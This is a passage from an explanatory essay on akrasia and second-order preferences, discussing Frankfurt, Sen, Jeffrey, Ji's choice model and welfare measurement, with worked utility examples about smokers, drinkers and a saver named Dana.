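"Prefers" is ambiguous in much the same way as "wants more". Tom has nothing to do tomorrow, thinks another glass would be best, and drinks it. Whether a utility function can distinguish him from Sam depends on what we mean by a preference.

| What "prefers" means | Sam prefers | Tom prefers | Does Sam maximise utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses | drinking | drinking | yes |
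| Judges better overall | stopping | drinking | no |
| Is more strongly motivated to do | drinking | drinking | yes |

If a preference is a pattern in choice, Sam prefers drinking because he drinks. This is close to Hare's view that the way to find out someone's principles is to study what he does. Hare argued from the meaning of "ought", whereas an economist gets a similar result by defining preference as choice. Nora Heinzelmann, also writing for the Brains Blog, imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really prefer a good night's sleep. An economist who ties preference to choice could not accept both the order and the remark as genuine. He would have no such trouble with a diner whose preference changed before she ordered.

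If a preference is an overall judgment, Sam prefers stopping. We can give stopping a utility of 1 and drinking a utility of 0, and say that he chose the option with the lower utility. This describes akrasia accurately, but his preferences no longer determine what he does. To predict his choice, we need to know something else, such as how strongly the wine tempts him. If we add 2 to drinking to represent that temptation, and assume that he chooses the option with the higher total, our prediction is correct. But Sam is then maximising the total, which an economist will naturally call his utility.

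Hausman's overall evaluations resemble this total. They include everything that moves a person, so Sam's would include his desire for the wine and would no longer be his better judgment.

On the third reading, a preference is a state of motivation. It explains Sam's drinking, which a mere pattern in his choices wouldn't do. However, Sam and Tom now rank the two options the same way, and the model leaves out Sam's belief that he should stop. A friend deciding whether to take the bottle away would want to know that Sam, unlike Tom, thinks he would be better off without the wine.

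One could keep all the information by representing judgment and motivation separately. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) do something similar in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, which builds on the work of philosopher John Broome. A person in their model has attitudes, including beliefs, preferences and intentions, which may not fit together. One requirement of rationality is that if she believes she ought to do something, she intends to do it. Sam violates this requirement because he believes he ought to stop but intends only to drink.

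Dietrich and colleagues also ask whether people can reason their way out of such a state. They find that reasoning can supply an attitude that someone's other attitudes require, but cannot in general make inconsistent attitudes consistent, because reasoning in their model adds attitudes and doesn't remove them. Sam could therefore reason his way to an intention to stop drinking and still intend to drink. The model can describe akrasia, but to predict when people will be akratic, an economist would have to add a theory of which intention they act on.

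### Can akrasia be rational?

Sam's judgment has been sensible so far, but a person's better judgment can be badly wrong. Some philosophers argue that acting against it may then be more rational than following it.

A well-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who acts against his better judgment when he helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because he thinks of Jim as Miss Watson's property, but when the time comes he can't bring himself to do it. Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that Huck's judgment left out important considerations, including his affection for Jim, and that a person who acts against her better judgment may be doing what she has most reason to do without knowing it.

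Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She is increasingly restless and sad, her talents lie elsewhere, and the students who thrive in the programme are very different from her. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts all this and decides to stay. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she shouldn't. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits most of her beliefs and desires and conflicts with just one of them. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she writes. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her as saying that following her best judgment can make someone seriously irrational when acting against it (akrasia) would make her only trivially irrational.

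Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is akratic. Huck says that he ought to turn Jim in, but he does the right thing for the right reasons. It isn't obvious why his words should be better evidence of what he judges best than his actions. The same doubt applies to Emily, who may have already concluded that she should leave without admitting it to herself.

Defenders of the traditional view can also reply that, even if Emily is right to quit, she has ignored her own conclusion about what her reasons support, so something has gone wrong in her thinking. This reply is compatible with much of what Arpaly says. Broome's requirement, as Dietrich and colleagues present it, forbids believing that one ought to do something while not intending to do it, but it doesn't specify which attitude should change. Emily could satisfy it by going back to chemistry or, far more sensibly, by giving up her belief that she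 should stay.

The same freedom allows Sam to satisfy the requirement by persuading himself that another glass is best, which hardly seems an improvement. McIntyre argued in 2006 that someone who breaks a resolution and admits that she is wrong to do so is usually more rational than someone who invents an excuse. If we criticise only the mismatch between judgment and action, we give people a reason to make excuses.

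These cases make it harder to use a utility function to give advice. An adviser who based Emily's utilities on her better judgment would tell her to finish the doctorate. If he based utilities on choices instead, he would approve of her leaving, but he would also have to approve of Sam's extra glass.

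## Can a utility model represent the wish not to want something?

Some smokers wish they didn't want to smoke. In the 1970s, philosophers and economists began to ask how such a second-order preference fits into a theory that describes people by how they rank their options. Amartya Sen thought the theory needed several rankings of the options and a ranking of those rankings. Richard Jeffrey thought one ranking was enough if it also covered facts about the person's own preferences.

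### Two addicts

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined two people addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. The other takes the drug whenever he craves it and never considers whether he wants to have the craving.

In Frankfurt's terms, a *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take the drug, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves him to act, and a *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire be his will. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and he has a second-order volition that the desire not to take it be his will. The other addict is a *wanton*, someone with no second-order volitions. A wanton may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which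 of them moves him to act.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He has no wish to take the drug, so he does not want the craving to be his will.

According to Frankfurt, having second-order volitions makes someone a person. He calls those who lack them wantons, including animals, small children and some adults, however good those adults are at working out how to get what they want. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of online notes, extends the idea to single actions, so that someone acts wantonly if the desire that moves her does not result from a second-order volition. A woman who usually cares about her motives might still act wantonly when she finishes a bag of crisps in front of the television.

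If the only options are taking the drug and not taking it, the same utility function fits both of Frankfurt's addicts, because both take the drug and are more strongly motivated to take it than to abstain. To tell them apart, a modeller has to give them something else to rank.

### Ranking the rankings

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists use a single ranking of options to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

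Sen's main example of the difference is *commitment*. Suppose you learn that someone is being tortured. If the knowledge makes you ill, your concern is what Sen calls sympathy, and stopping the torture would also make you feel better. If you feel no worse off but think that torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they believe is worse for them.

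To make room for commitment, Sen proposed that people can rank whole rankings. He had illustrated the idea in 1974 with the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves ten. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twenty. A prisoner might rank these outcomes in several ways:

| The prisoner's ranking | If the other stays silent | If the other confesses |
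|---|---|---|
| Selfish | confess | confess |
| Assurance | stay silent | confess |
| Other-regarding | stay silent | stay silent |

Each prisoner serves ten years if both act on the selfish ranking, but only two if both act as if they had the other-regarding ranking, which is better for both even by the selfish ranking. They also serve two years if both act on the assurance ranking and each trusts the other to stay silent. Sen suggested that, morally, the other-regarding ranking comes first, the assurance ranking second and the selfish one last. A prisoner can accept this order and still have the selfish ranking, in which case he has a preference he would prefer not to have.

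Second-order preferences need not be about morality. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". She prefers lamb to the vegetarian dish, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference. She may order the vegetarian dish for that reason, and an observer could not then tell from her choice whether she likes vegetarian food or only wishes she did. Sen accepted that economists cannot find evidence of commitment just by watching people choose, and thought they would also need introspection and discussion.

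Commitment is less clearly a problem for utility maximisation. *Rational Fools* assumes that a person prefers one thing to another only if she believes she will be better off with it. As *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* explains, committed action then conflicts with preference by definition. But if a preference is an overall evaluation, as Hausman holds, the person who intervenes to stop the torture prefers intervening. Her utility function doesn't have to measure what is good for her, so she can act from commitment and still maximise utility.

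This defends the formal theory but doesn't answer Sen's complaint about using one ranking for several purposes. An overall ranking that puts intervening first doesn't show whether the person acts from sympathy or commitment, or whether she would rather care less about strangers.

Sen criticised the economist John Harsanyi, who gave each person a set of ethical preferences and a set of personal ones, for not saying which she should follow when they conflict. Sen's own ranking of rankings is also incomplete. It shows which ranking the prisoner would most like to have, but not whether he will act on it or how much he would give up to have it.

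### Preferences as propositions

In Jeffrey's framework, "she prefers smoking" is a proposition like any other, so the smoker can rank it. Jeffrey developed this idea in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974).

Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains how Jeffrey's logic expresses preferences about preferences. Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences to make a new one, as "if … then" does. If *S* stands for "she smokes", then "*S* Pref not-*S*" is also a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref". The same connective can therefore express a preference about a preference, and further preferences about that one.

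Call the sentence "she prefers smoking" *P*. Together, *S* and *P* allow four possibilities. The numbers here are made up for illustration:

| | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes and prefers smoking | 5 | 0.70 |
| She smokes but doesn't prefer it | 1 | 0.02 |
| She prefers smoking but doesn't smoke | 0 | 0.20 |
| She neither smokes nor prefers it | 6 | 0.08 |

The smoker would most like neither to smoke nor to want to. Smoking while wanting to is nearly as good, because she at least enjoys it. Wanting to smoke but not smoking is the worst of the four combinations of desire and behavior.

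Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of smoking as an average of the two cases in which she smokes, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(*S*) = (0.70 × 5 + 0.02 × 1) / 0.72 ≈ 4.9

The same calculation for not smoking is (0.20 × 0 + 0.08 × 6) / 0.28 ≈ 1.7, so she prefers smoking. For having the preference we average the first and third rows, and for lacking it the second and fourth:

Des(*P*) = (0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × 0) / 0.90 ≈ 3.9

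Des(not-*P*) = (0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 6) / 0.10 = 5.0

She prefers smoking to not smoking, and she prefers lacking that preference to having it. Her attitudes don't break any axiom. In her ranking of all four propositions, lacking the preference comes first, then smoking, then having the preference, then not smoking. This ranking is complete and transitive. She may feel torn, but her two preferences are consistent because they compare different pairs of things.

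The same kind of table can describe Frankfurt's doctor. Suppose he values craving the drug without taking it at 6, doing neither at 5, and taking it at 0. If he is almost certain that he won't take it, having the craving is worth nearly 6 to him and lacking it about 5. So he prefers not to take the drug but prefers to crave it. To represent a second-order volition, a modeller could add a proposition about which desire moves him to act.

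Jeffrey's method also measures the strength of such preferences. In the example, lacking the preference is worth 1.1 units more to the smoker than having it. We could compare this difference with the cost to her of treating the craving, which a ranking of rankings alone would not let us do.

### When the model gives the wrong answer

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose the smoker values the four possibilities as before but thinks she nearly always does what she prefers. The probabilities are now 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, in the order of the rows above.

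| | Original probabilities | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Not smoking | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Having the preference | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Lacking the preference | 5.0 | 5.5 |

With the new probabilities, not smoking ranks above smoking. If she doesn't smoke, the chance that she lacks the preference is now 91% rather than 29%, so not smoking is strong evidence that she has what she most wants, a life without the craving.

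This result is awkward because the smoker prefers not smoking by the model's own measure, yet she is 89% sure that she prefers smoking. So she is probably wrong about her own preference. Jeffrey's axioms allow this because they treat *P* like any other proposition and don't require it to be true when smoking has the higher score. A modeller who wants the smoker to know her own preferences has to add that requirement.

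It is also doubtful that she should value not smoking so highly, because if she has the craving, leaving the cigarette in the packet won't remove it. *Causal decision theorists* hold that people should evaluate an act by what it would cause and ignore what it is merely evidence for. On their approach, the probability that she has the preference is 0.89 whether or not she smokes. Smoking then scores 0.89 × 5 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 4.6 and not smoking scores 0.11 × 6 ≈ 0.7, so she again prefers smoking.

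The other difficulty arises if she knows exactly what she prefers. Not-*P* and both possibilities that make it up then have probability zero. Calculating the desirability of lacking the preference would mean dividing zero by zero, so it is undefined. In this model, a smoker who is certain that she wants to smoke therefore can't wish that she didn't.

Only complete certainty has this effect. If the probability that she lacks the preference fell to one in a thousand, and the two possibilities within it stayed in the same proportion, lacking it would still be worth 5.0. But it is odd for the wish to disappear once she is certain she has the preference, since most unwilling smokers have no doubt about their craving.

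The difficulty arises because the theory measures a proposition's desirability by how good it would be to learn that it is true, which depends on what the person already believes. *Desire Expectation Invariance* makes the more general point that, in the theory's standard version, a proposition's desirability is not independent of its probability. In the smoker's case, the average over the four original possibilities is 4.0. As she becomes certain that she has the preference, the desirability of having it moves towards the average of everything she thinks possible, because she has nothing left to learn from it.

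One remedy is to let *P* refer to what she will prefer next month. She can be sure of today's craving but unsure of next month's, and she can compare a future with the craving to one without it when she thinks about seeing a doctor. This seems to fit many people who want to change. It doesn't cover someone who is dying, expects to want cigarettes until the end, and regrets the craving.

### Must a rational person like her own preferences?

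Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in 2018 that Jeffrey's approach fails for a more basic reason. He claimed that, on certain plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If Pérez Carballo is right, the unwilling addict's trouble can't be a preference he would prefer not to have, and we need another way to describe it.

We can reconstruct an argument for this conclusion from two assumptions:

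1. A person's preferences matter to her only because of what they lead her to do.
2. If she preferred smoking she would smoke, and if she preferred not smoking she wouldn't.

Now suppose that she prefers smoking. By the second assumption, this preference leads her to smoke, and the opposite one leads her not to. By the first assumption, this is the only difference between the two preferences that matters to her. Since she likes smoking better, she must prefer to prefer smoking. The same argument applies to any other choice. Her own ranking always leads her to the option she ranks highest, while a different ranking would sometimes lead her to something she likes less and never to anything she likes more.

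We can check this with the original probabilities. Suppose that smoking is worth 5 and not smoking is worth 2, whether or not she has the preference. If she has it, the chance that she smokes is 0.70 / 0.90, or 78%. If she lacks it, the chance is 20%. Having the preference is then worth about 4.3 and lacking it is worth 2.6, so she is glad to have it.

A defender of Jeffrey should reject the first assumption. In the original table, the preference for smoking matters in its own right. Smoking is worth 5 with that preference and 1 without it, while not smoking is worth 0 with it and 6 without it. An unsatisfied craving is unpleasant, which alone gives her a reason to want to be rid of it.

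A critic could reply that the smoker then objects to a feeling, not to a preference. If a pill made her craving painless but left her smoking as much as before, she might have no further complaint. This is probably true of some smokers. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict would still object after taking the pill, because he doesn't want the craving to govern what he does. Some people are also ashamed of preferences that cause them no discomfort and that they will never act on, such as preferring that a successful friend fail.

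The second assumption is also open to doubt. If a preference is a judgment about what is best, people don't always do what they prefer. But denying the assumption won't explain the wish not to want something. If the smoker's preference had no effect on what she did, and she cared only about her actions, she would have no reason to care whether she had the preference.

The numerical example also creates a difficulty for Jeffrey. The smoker whose values are 5 and 2 doesn't care about her preferences in themselves, and she could easily be one of Frankfurt's wantons. But the model still implies that she prefers to prefer smoking, by 4.3 to 2.6, because that preference makes smoking likelier. Jeffrey's single measure of desirability doesn't distinguish a preference that someone endorses from one that just makes a good outcome likelier, so we have to look at the four values behind the averages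 to tell which it is.

Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. He argues that people who want to desire something for its own sake must already have that desire, at least as one of the desires they deliberate with, because they are consciously aware of wanting it. In his view, the difference between the two desires is merely verbal, so a smoker who wants, in this way, to want to stop already wants to stop.

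Even if Senderowicz is right about desires, his conclusion doesn't directly carry over to preferences. A smoker can want both to smoke and to stop, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but she can't prefer each to the other. She may have the desire to stop that she wishes to have and still prefer smoking overall.

### Ranking acts of choosing

Ji proposes a model that economists could apply to observed choices. Ji takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to *behave* as if one had it. The model ranks acts of choosing. The pair (*x*, *A*) stands for choosing option *x* from menu *A* and giving up everything else on it. For a man who is trying to stop drinking, choosing coffee when beer is on the menu is a different act from choosing it when there is nothing else.

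Ji's model is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volitions than to the wish to be rid of a craving, because it concerns which preference determines the choice. Ji illustrates the difference with a wife, Amy, who may be upset because the dishes are still dirty, or because her husband chose not to wash them. She may also be upset when he washes them willingly, because she knows he dislikes it. Ji's model covers the husband's choice but not his dislike. Similarly, a smoker who craves a cigarette every day but never smokes again could count as fully successful under the model.

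Ji first supposes that a person cares only about acts of choosing, not about what she ends up with. The main axiom, *Relativity*, is that for any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good an act as some choice from the other. If every choice from one menu were better than every choice from another, she would be judging what was on offer, not how anyone chose. Relativity also implies that all choices from one-option menus are equally good, because the chooser gives nothing up.

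Together with versions of the usual axioms for expected utility and an ideal ranking that stays the same from menu to menu, Relativity yields the formula

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*))

The function *v* represents the ranking of options the person thinks she should ideally have. The function *r* picks one option from each menu as a reference point, and choosing this option is exactly as good as having had no choice. *V* therefore measures how far the chosen option is above or below the reference point in the ideal ranking. Ji interprets a positive value as something like pride, and a negative one as guilt or disappointment.

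Suppose coffee has a *v* of 10 for the man trying to stop drinking and beer has a *v* of 4. How he judges his choice between them depends on his reference point, which may be a lottery because Ji allows people to choose at random:

| Reference point | He chooses coffee | He chooses beer |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | −6 |
| Beer | 6 | 0 |
| A coin toss between them | 3 | −3 |

If his reference point is coffee, he can feel guilty but never proud, so he would rather not have the choice if there is any chance that he will choose beer. Ji calls this attitude *pure paternalism*. If his reference point is beer, he has nothing to lose by choosing. Ji calls this *pure libertarianism*.

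The paternalist's value of −6 for choosing beer resembles Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control cost. Both are the difference between the *v* of the chosen option and the highest *v* on the menu. But Gul and Pesendorfer's *v* measures temptation, so in their model the man would suffer for choosing coffee. In Ji's model he suffers for choosing beer, because *v* measures an ideal.

Because *V* compares each choice with a reference point, a worse choice can lead to a better outcome. Ji imagines an investor looking for a business partner who cares about money. One candidate chose $10 over nothing, and another chose $20 over $30. The second made more money, but the first showed the preference the investor wants.

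### How could one test Ji's model?

People usually care about both what they get and how they choose, so their behaviour won't show second-order preferences in isolation. Ji suggests three tests, all based on the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money between himself and someone who has no say.

Suppose the dictator would like to be fair but expects to be selfish. He can take $5 and give $5, or take $8 and give $1. If he chooses the even split, he behaves better than he expected and feels proud. Now we add a third option, $9 for him and $6 for the other person. Both get more than under either of the first two options, so he will choose it, and he has no reason to feel proud of doing so.

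Suppose the even split has a *v* of 6, the selfish division has 2 and the new division has 8, and his reference point is whatever he expects himself to choose. With only the first two divisions available, the even split gives him a *V* of 6 − 2 = 4. With all three, he chooses the new division, and his *V* is 8 − 8 = 0. If he cares enough about how he chooses, he may want the best division removed from his options.

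The first test is whether anyone wants this. Models of temptation can't easily explain it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, for instance, an option that is both the best and the most tempting does no harm, because people choose it without effort. The second test combines people's choices with reports of how they feel. Ji's model predicts that removing the best division can make an altruistic dictator better off if the amounts of money are close enough.

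In the third test, the person who will receive the money appoints the dictator. She first sees which options several candidates had in earlier games with other people, and what they chose. She can't benefit from those earlier outcomes, so when she ranks the candidates she is ranking acts of choosing. An experimenter could use her rankings to test each of the axioms, including Relativity. Voters and employers do something similar when they judge candidates by their past decisions.

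*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) presents a model in which the person evaluating a choice cares about both its outcome and what it reveals. The axioms allow an economist to identify these two preferences separately. If a drinker chooses coffee over beer, one part of the model concerns the coffee he gets and another concerns his having made that choice.

The appointment test avoids the difficulty of separating the two, but only by looking at how people judge one another. The recipient wants a generous dictator because she wants more money. Someone who wishes he were more generous himself would not have that motive, and his choices might violate Relativity even if hers did not.

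## Should the preference a person endorses override the one she has?

Dana has received a $500 bonus. She prefers spending it to saving it, but she would prefer to be someone who preferred saving. The two preferences are consistent, and Jeffrey's framework can represent both. But a friend advising Dana still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Taking sides in one's own conflict

Frankfurt argues in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain by wanting it to determine what he does, and so withdraws from his craving. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

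Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore his craving if it faded. He couldn't stop either, but he takes the drug freely because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Whether a person endorses a desire can affect whether her action is her own, even if she would have acted the same way regardless. If Dana similarly identifies with her desire to save, a friend who encourages her to spend is siding with one of her desires against Dana herself.

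However, Frankfurt accepts that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. His theory may explain which desire is Dana's own, but it doesn't follow that acting on that desire would be sensible.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. An addict may desire his next high without valuing it, since he would be glad to lose the desire. If Lewis is right, Dana values saving, and it seems reasonable to advise her to follow her values. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, is a difficult case for Lewis because he doesn't seem to value the drug. A defender of Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that we should count only desires that people want to have for their own sake.

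Mele (1992), in *Akrasia, Self-Control, and Second-Order Desires*, considers a decision theory in which higher-order preferences "trump" the lower-order ones they compete with. On such a theory, Dana should save the bonus however much she prefers to spend it. But Mele holds that a higher-order desire is not the same as a decisive judgment about what is best. If he is right, we need some other reason to let higher-order preferences override lower-order ones.

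### More desires in the contest

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are just desires. Adding them to a conflict increases "the number of contenders" without giving any contender a special place. Someone could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as Frankfurt's wanton is to which of his first-order desires wins.

We could require Dana to have a third-order desire that endorses her second-order one, but we could then ask the same question about the third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that a person can identify "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that her commitment then settles every further question about higher-order desires. Watson found this arbitrary, because such a commitment seems to mean only that she refuses to go any further.

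Frankfurt later agreed that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He then compared a person making such a commitment to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, Dana can stop reflecting once she is confident that more reflection wouldn't change her mind.

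This is a good answer to the regress, but it makes second-order desires less important. Dana could be just as confident about a first-order desire, such as the desire to spend, without asking which desires she wants to have. Watson had already made a similar point. He thought people usually commit to a course of action rather than to one of their desires.

Watson instead distinguished what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. When she deliberates, she usually asks what is most worth doing, not which of her desires she would like to win. If Dana concludes that saving is more worthwhile, she will also want her desire to save to win. She has this second-order desire because of her conclusion about saving, so it gives her no additional reason to save.

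A person's values may not determine which preferences represent her either. Watson himself admitted in 1987 that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action they don't judge to be best.

### When the second-order preference is the problem

People can also have second-order preferences that they would do better to ignore. The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) gives the example of Kara, who wants to prefer spending now to saving now. Suppose Kara is a careful saver who envies her extravagant friends. If second-order preferences overrode first-order ones, she ought to spend her savings, which seems like bad advice.

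In an example from A. C. W. Bethel, a man wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't. After thinking it over, he concludes that he should try to get rid of the wish not to want it, because that wish is spoiling his fun. His considered judgment goes against his second-order desire.

Some second-order preferences may be left over from a person's upbringing. Watson describes someone who has learned to think that divorce is always wrong and still feels averse to it, although she sees no justification for staying in her marriage. A strict upbringing might similarly make a man ashamed of enjoying expensive meals long after he has stopped believing they are wrong. He would prefer not to have the taste, but he should probably try to lose the shame instead.

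Pettigrew points out that second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. A person without children may prefer her present life and also prefer to remain someone who prefers it. If she adopts a child, she will probably come to prefer being a parent and be glad that she does. Her second-order preferences then conflict over time just as her first-order ones do, so she can't use them to decide which first-order preference to follow. Pettigrew also asks why a person whose first- and second-order preferences conflict should change the first-order one rather than the second-order one.

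Second-order preferences may be more useful for dealing with brief temptations. Dana might want a new coat when she sees it in a shop window and still wish she didn't want it. But even then, second-order preferences are not completely reliable because, as Watson notes, a desire can distort a person's evaluations while it lasts.

### Following a preference and changing it

Bruckner thinks second-order preferences are relevant only to actions that help to change or maintain a person's first-order preferences. In his view, they give us no reason for or against an action aimed at an ordinary end, such as buying a coat. He rejects both the trumping theory and the weaker view that endorsing a preference gives it some extra weight.

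Suppose that Dana gets a $500 bonus every month and values the possibilities as follows:

| | Prefers spending | Prefers saving |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the bonus | 6 | 2 |
| Saves the bonus | 4 | 9 |

She would most like to be a contented saver, but at the moment she prefers spending. If saving this month's bonus won't change that preference, she is choosing between 6 units from spending and 4 from saving, so she should spend. Under the trumping theory, she should save, which would leave her with 4 units and the same unwanted preference.

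Suppose that, before her next bonus arrives, she could take a course on managing money. It costs her 1 unit and has an even chance of making her prefer saving. Next month is worth 6 without the course and 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.5 with it, so she should take the course. Her second-order preference matters to this choice because the course may change what she prefers.

Suppose that saving this month has a one-in-four chance of making her prefer saving throughout the next twelve months. She would lose 2 units now but could expect to gain 0.25 × 12 × 3 = 9 units later, so she should save. Bruckner's view and the trumping theory both imply this, but on Bruckner's view she should save only because doing so might change her preference.

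Bruckner follows Jeffrey in putting second-order preferences into the same ordering as everything else a person cares about. In the table, Dana's wish to be a saver appears as the difference between 9 and 6. Because this wish is weighed with her other preferences, a high enough cost can outweigh it. If the course cost 2 units instead of 1, taking it would be worth 5.5, and she would do better to stay as she is.

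It also matters why Dana would prefer to prefer saving. If she worries about being poor at seventy, she has a reason to save this bonus whether or not she ever comes to enjoy saving. Her friend should treat this as an ordinary reason to save, which the 4 in the table should already reflect. If Dana judges that saving is better overall and spends the money anyway, her problem is akrasia. But if she only admires thrifty people and wants to be more like them, she has a reason to change her tastes, and it is much less clear that she has a reason to save money she would rather spend.

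Bruckner's restriction works less well for preferences that people are ashamed of. Suppose a man prefers not to sit next to foreigners on the bus. He hates having this preference but can't get rid of it before the bus arrives. He might have an ordinary moral reason to sit next to a foreigner, because moving away could hurt that person's feelings, but suppose nobody would notice. He may still object to letting this preference determine where he sits, although he would change seats for a better view. He has a second-order volition, in Frankfurt's sense, and it seems relevant to what he should do now even if sitting there won't change his preferences.

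We can still represent his attitudes in a single ordering if we distinguish changing seats out of dislike from changing seats for the view. This case therefore counts against Bruckner's restriction more than against his proposal to put all of a person's preferences into one ordering.

### What people think the true self is

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that most people do not think endorsing a desire makes it more truly one's own. We might expect them to think so if it were true.

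Knobe begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think that the craving is not part of her true self. He then reverses the conflict, so that Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she could get over her aversion and fit in with her friends who use it. People tend to say that the aversion is part of her true self, which suggests that they don't exclude a desire just because she rejects it.

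Knobe draws on experiments in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people believe a person's true self leads her towards what is good. They exclude Sandra's craving for heroin from her true self because they think heroin is bad, and her own rejection of the craving has little to do with their judgment.

To separate the two explanations, we need a conflict in which neither desire seems especially good or bad. In Knobe's example, a student named Sandra is choosing between two subjects. She stays up at night reading about the first, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study the second and wishes she didn't want to study the first. According to Knobe, most people see her unreflective desire as more a part of her true self, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's theory would lead us to expect.

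These findings weaken the argument from the unwilling addict, since we may sympathise with his second-order volition mainly because we agree with him about the drug. They don't refute Frankfurt, because ordinary opinion about the true self could be wrong. It also isn't obvious that people should do what their true selves want.

People may also have a good reason for their view of the student. Her late-night reading is evidence of what she cares about, and she may have formed her considered opinion without taking such evidence into account, as Emily did when she formed her belief that she should finish her chemistry doctorate.

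### Measuring welfare

Economists usually judge how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied. When someone's preferences conflict, economists need to know which ones to count.

The economist David George, who began writing about second-order preferences in 1984, used them to criticise markets. Suppose that advertising makes a woman prefer chocolate to fruit, although she would prefer to prefer fruit. She then buys chocolate voluntarily, and a standard economist would say that each purchase makes her better off. George would add that the advertising has made her worse off by giving her a preference she doesn't want. He compared such preferences to pollution, since the chocolate company doesn't have to compensate her for the harm and so has little reason to avoid it.

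An example from Derek Parfit gives some support to George's approach. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that every morning you strongly desire another dose. The doses are free and neither pleasant nor unpleasant. You would satisfy one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to believe that this would make your life better. One possible explanation is that you never wanted to have the desire.

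Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being*, rejects the idea that only second-order desires count. He distinguishes merely being disposed to get something from finding it genuinely attractive, and argues that only desires involving genuine attraction affect welfare. On his view, the daily injection doesn't benefit you because it doesn't appeal to you.

One of Heathwood's examples is a problem for anyone who counts only endorsed desires. A smoker resolves to quit, spends a month resisting intense cravings, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Throughout the month he did what he most wanted to do, and we can suppose he fully endorsed his desire not to smoke. But the month was miserable and he died too soon to benefit from quitting, so he would have been better off smoking.

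Tandem change also makes welfare hard to measure by second-order preferences. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve agrees that any measure based on preferences should include people's preferences about their own preferences. Being committed to a friend, for example, involves wanting to go on caring about her. But he doubts that any such measure can deal with changes in those preferences.

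Paul is a struggling artist. By his present standards, which assess both his circumstances and his preferences, his life scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while life as a successful banker who loves banking would score only 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would give that life a 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, the change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but this method ignores his present wish not to become such a person. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, the change lowers his welfare to 0.3, and years later we would still have to call him badly off by standards he no longer accepts. Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health and leisure. The list would include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

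In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion based only on choices. Under it, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They include choices she makes in different situations, even if the differences affect what she chooses without changing the options. The workers in Amsterdam who ordered fruit a week ahead and then took chocolate chose differently at different times, so by this criterion neither snack is better for them. But if they never chose stale crisps when chocolate or fruit was available, both are better than the crisps.

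This cautious approach doesn't settle many of the cases where people are in conflict with themselves. It does settle Dana's case if she always spends her bonus, because spending then counts as better for her than saving. Her second-order preference matters only if it affects her choices, for example by leading her to pay for the money-management course. George, by contrast, could count her as worse off for having the preference for spending even if she never did anything about it.

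### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists hope to correct people's preferences before using them to measure welfare. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, calls this *preference purification*. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed one method in 2001, mainly for professionals, such as doctors, who act on behalf of others.

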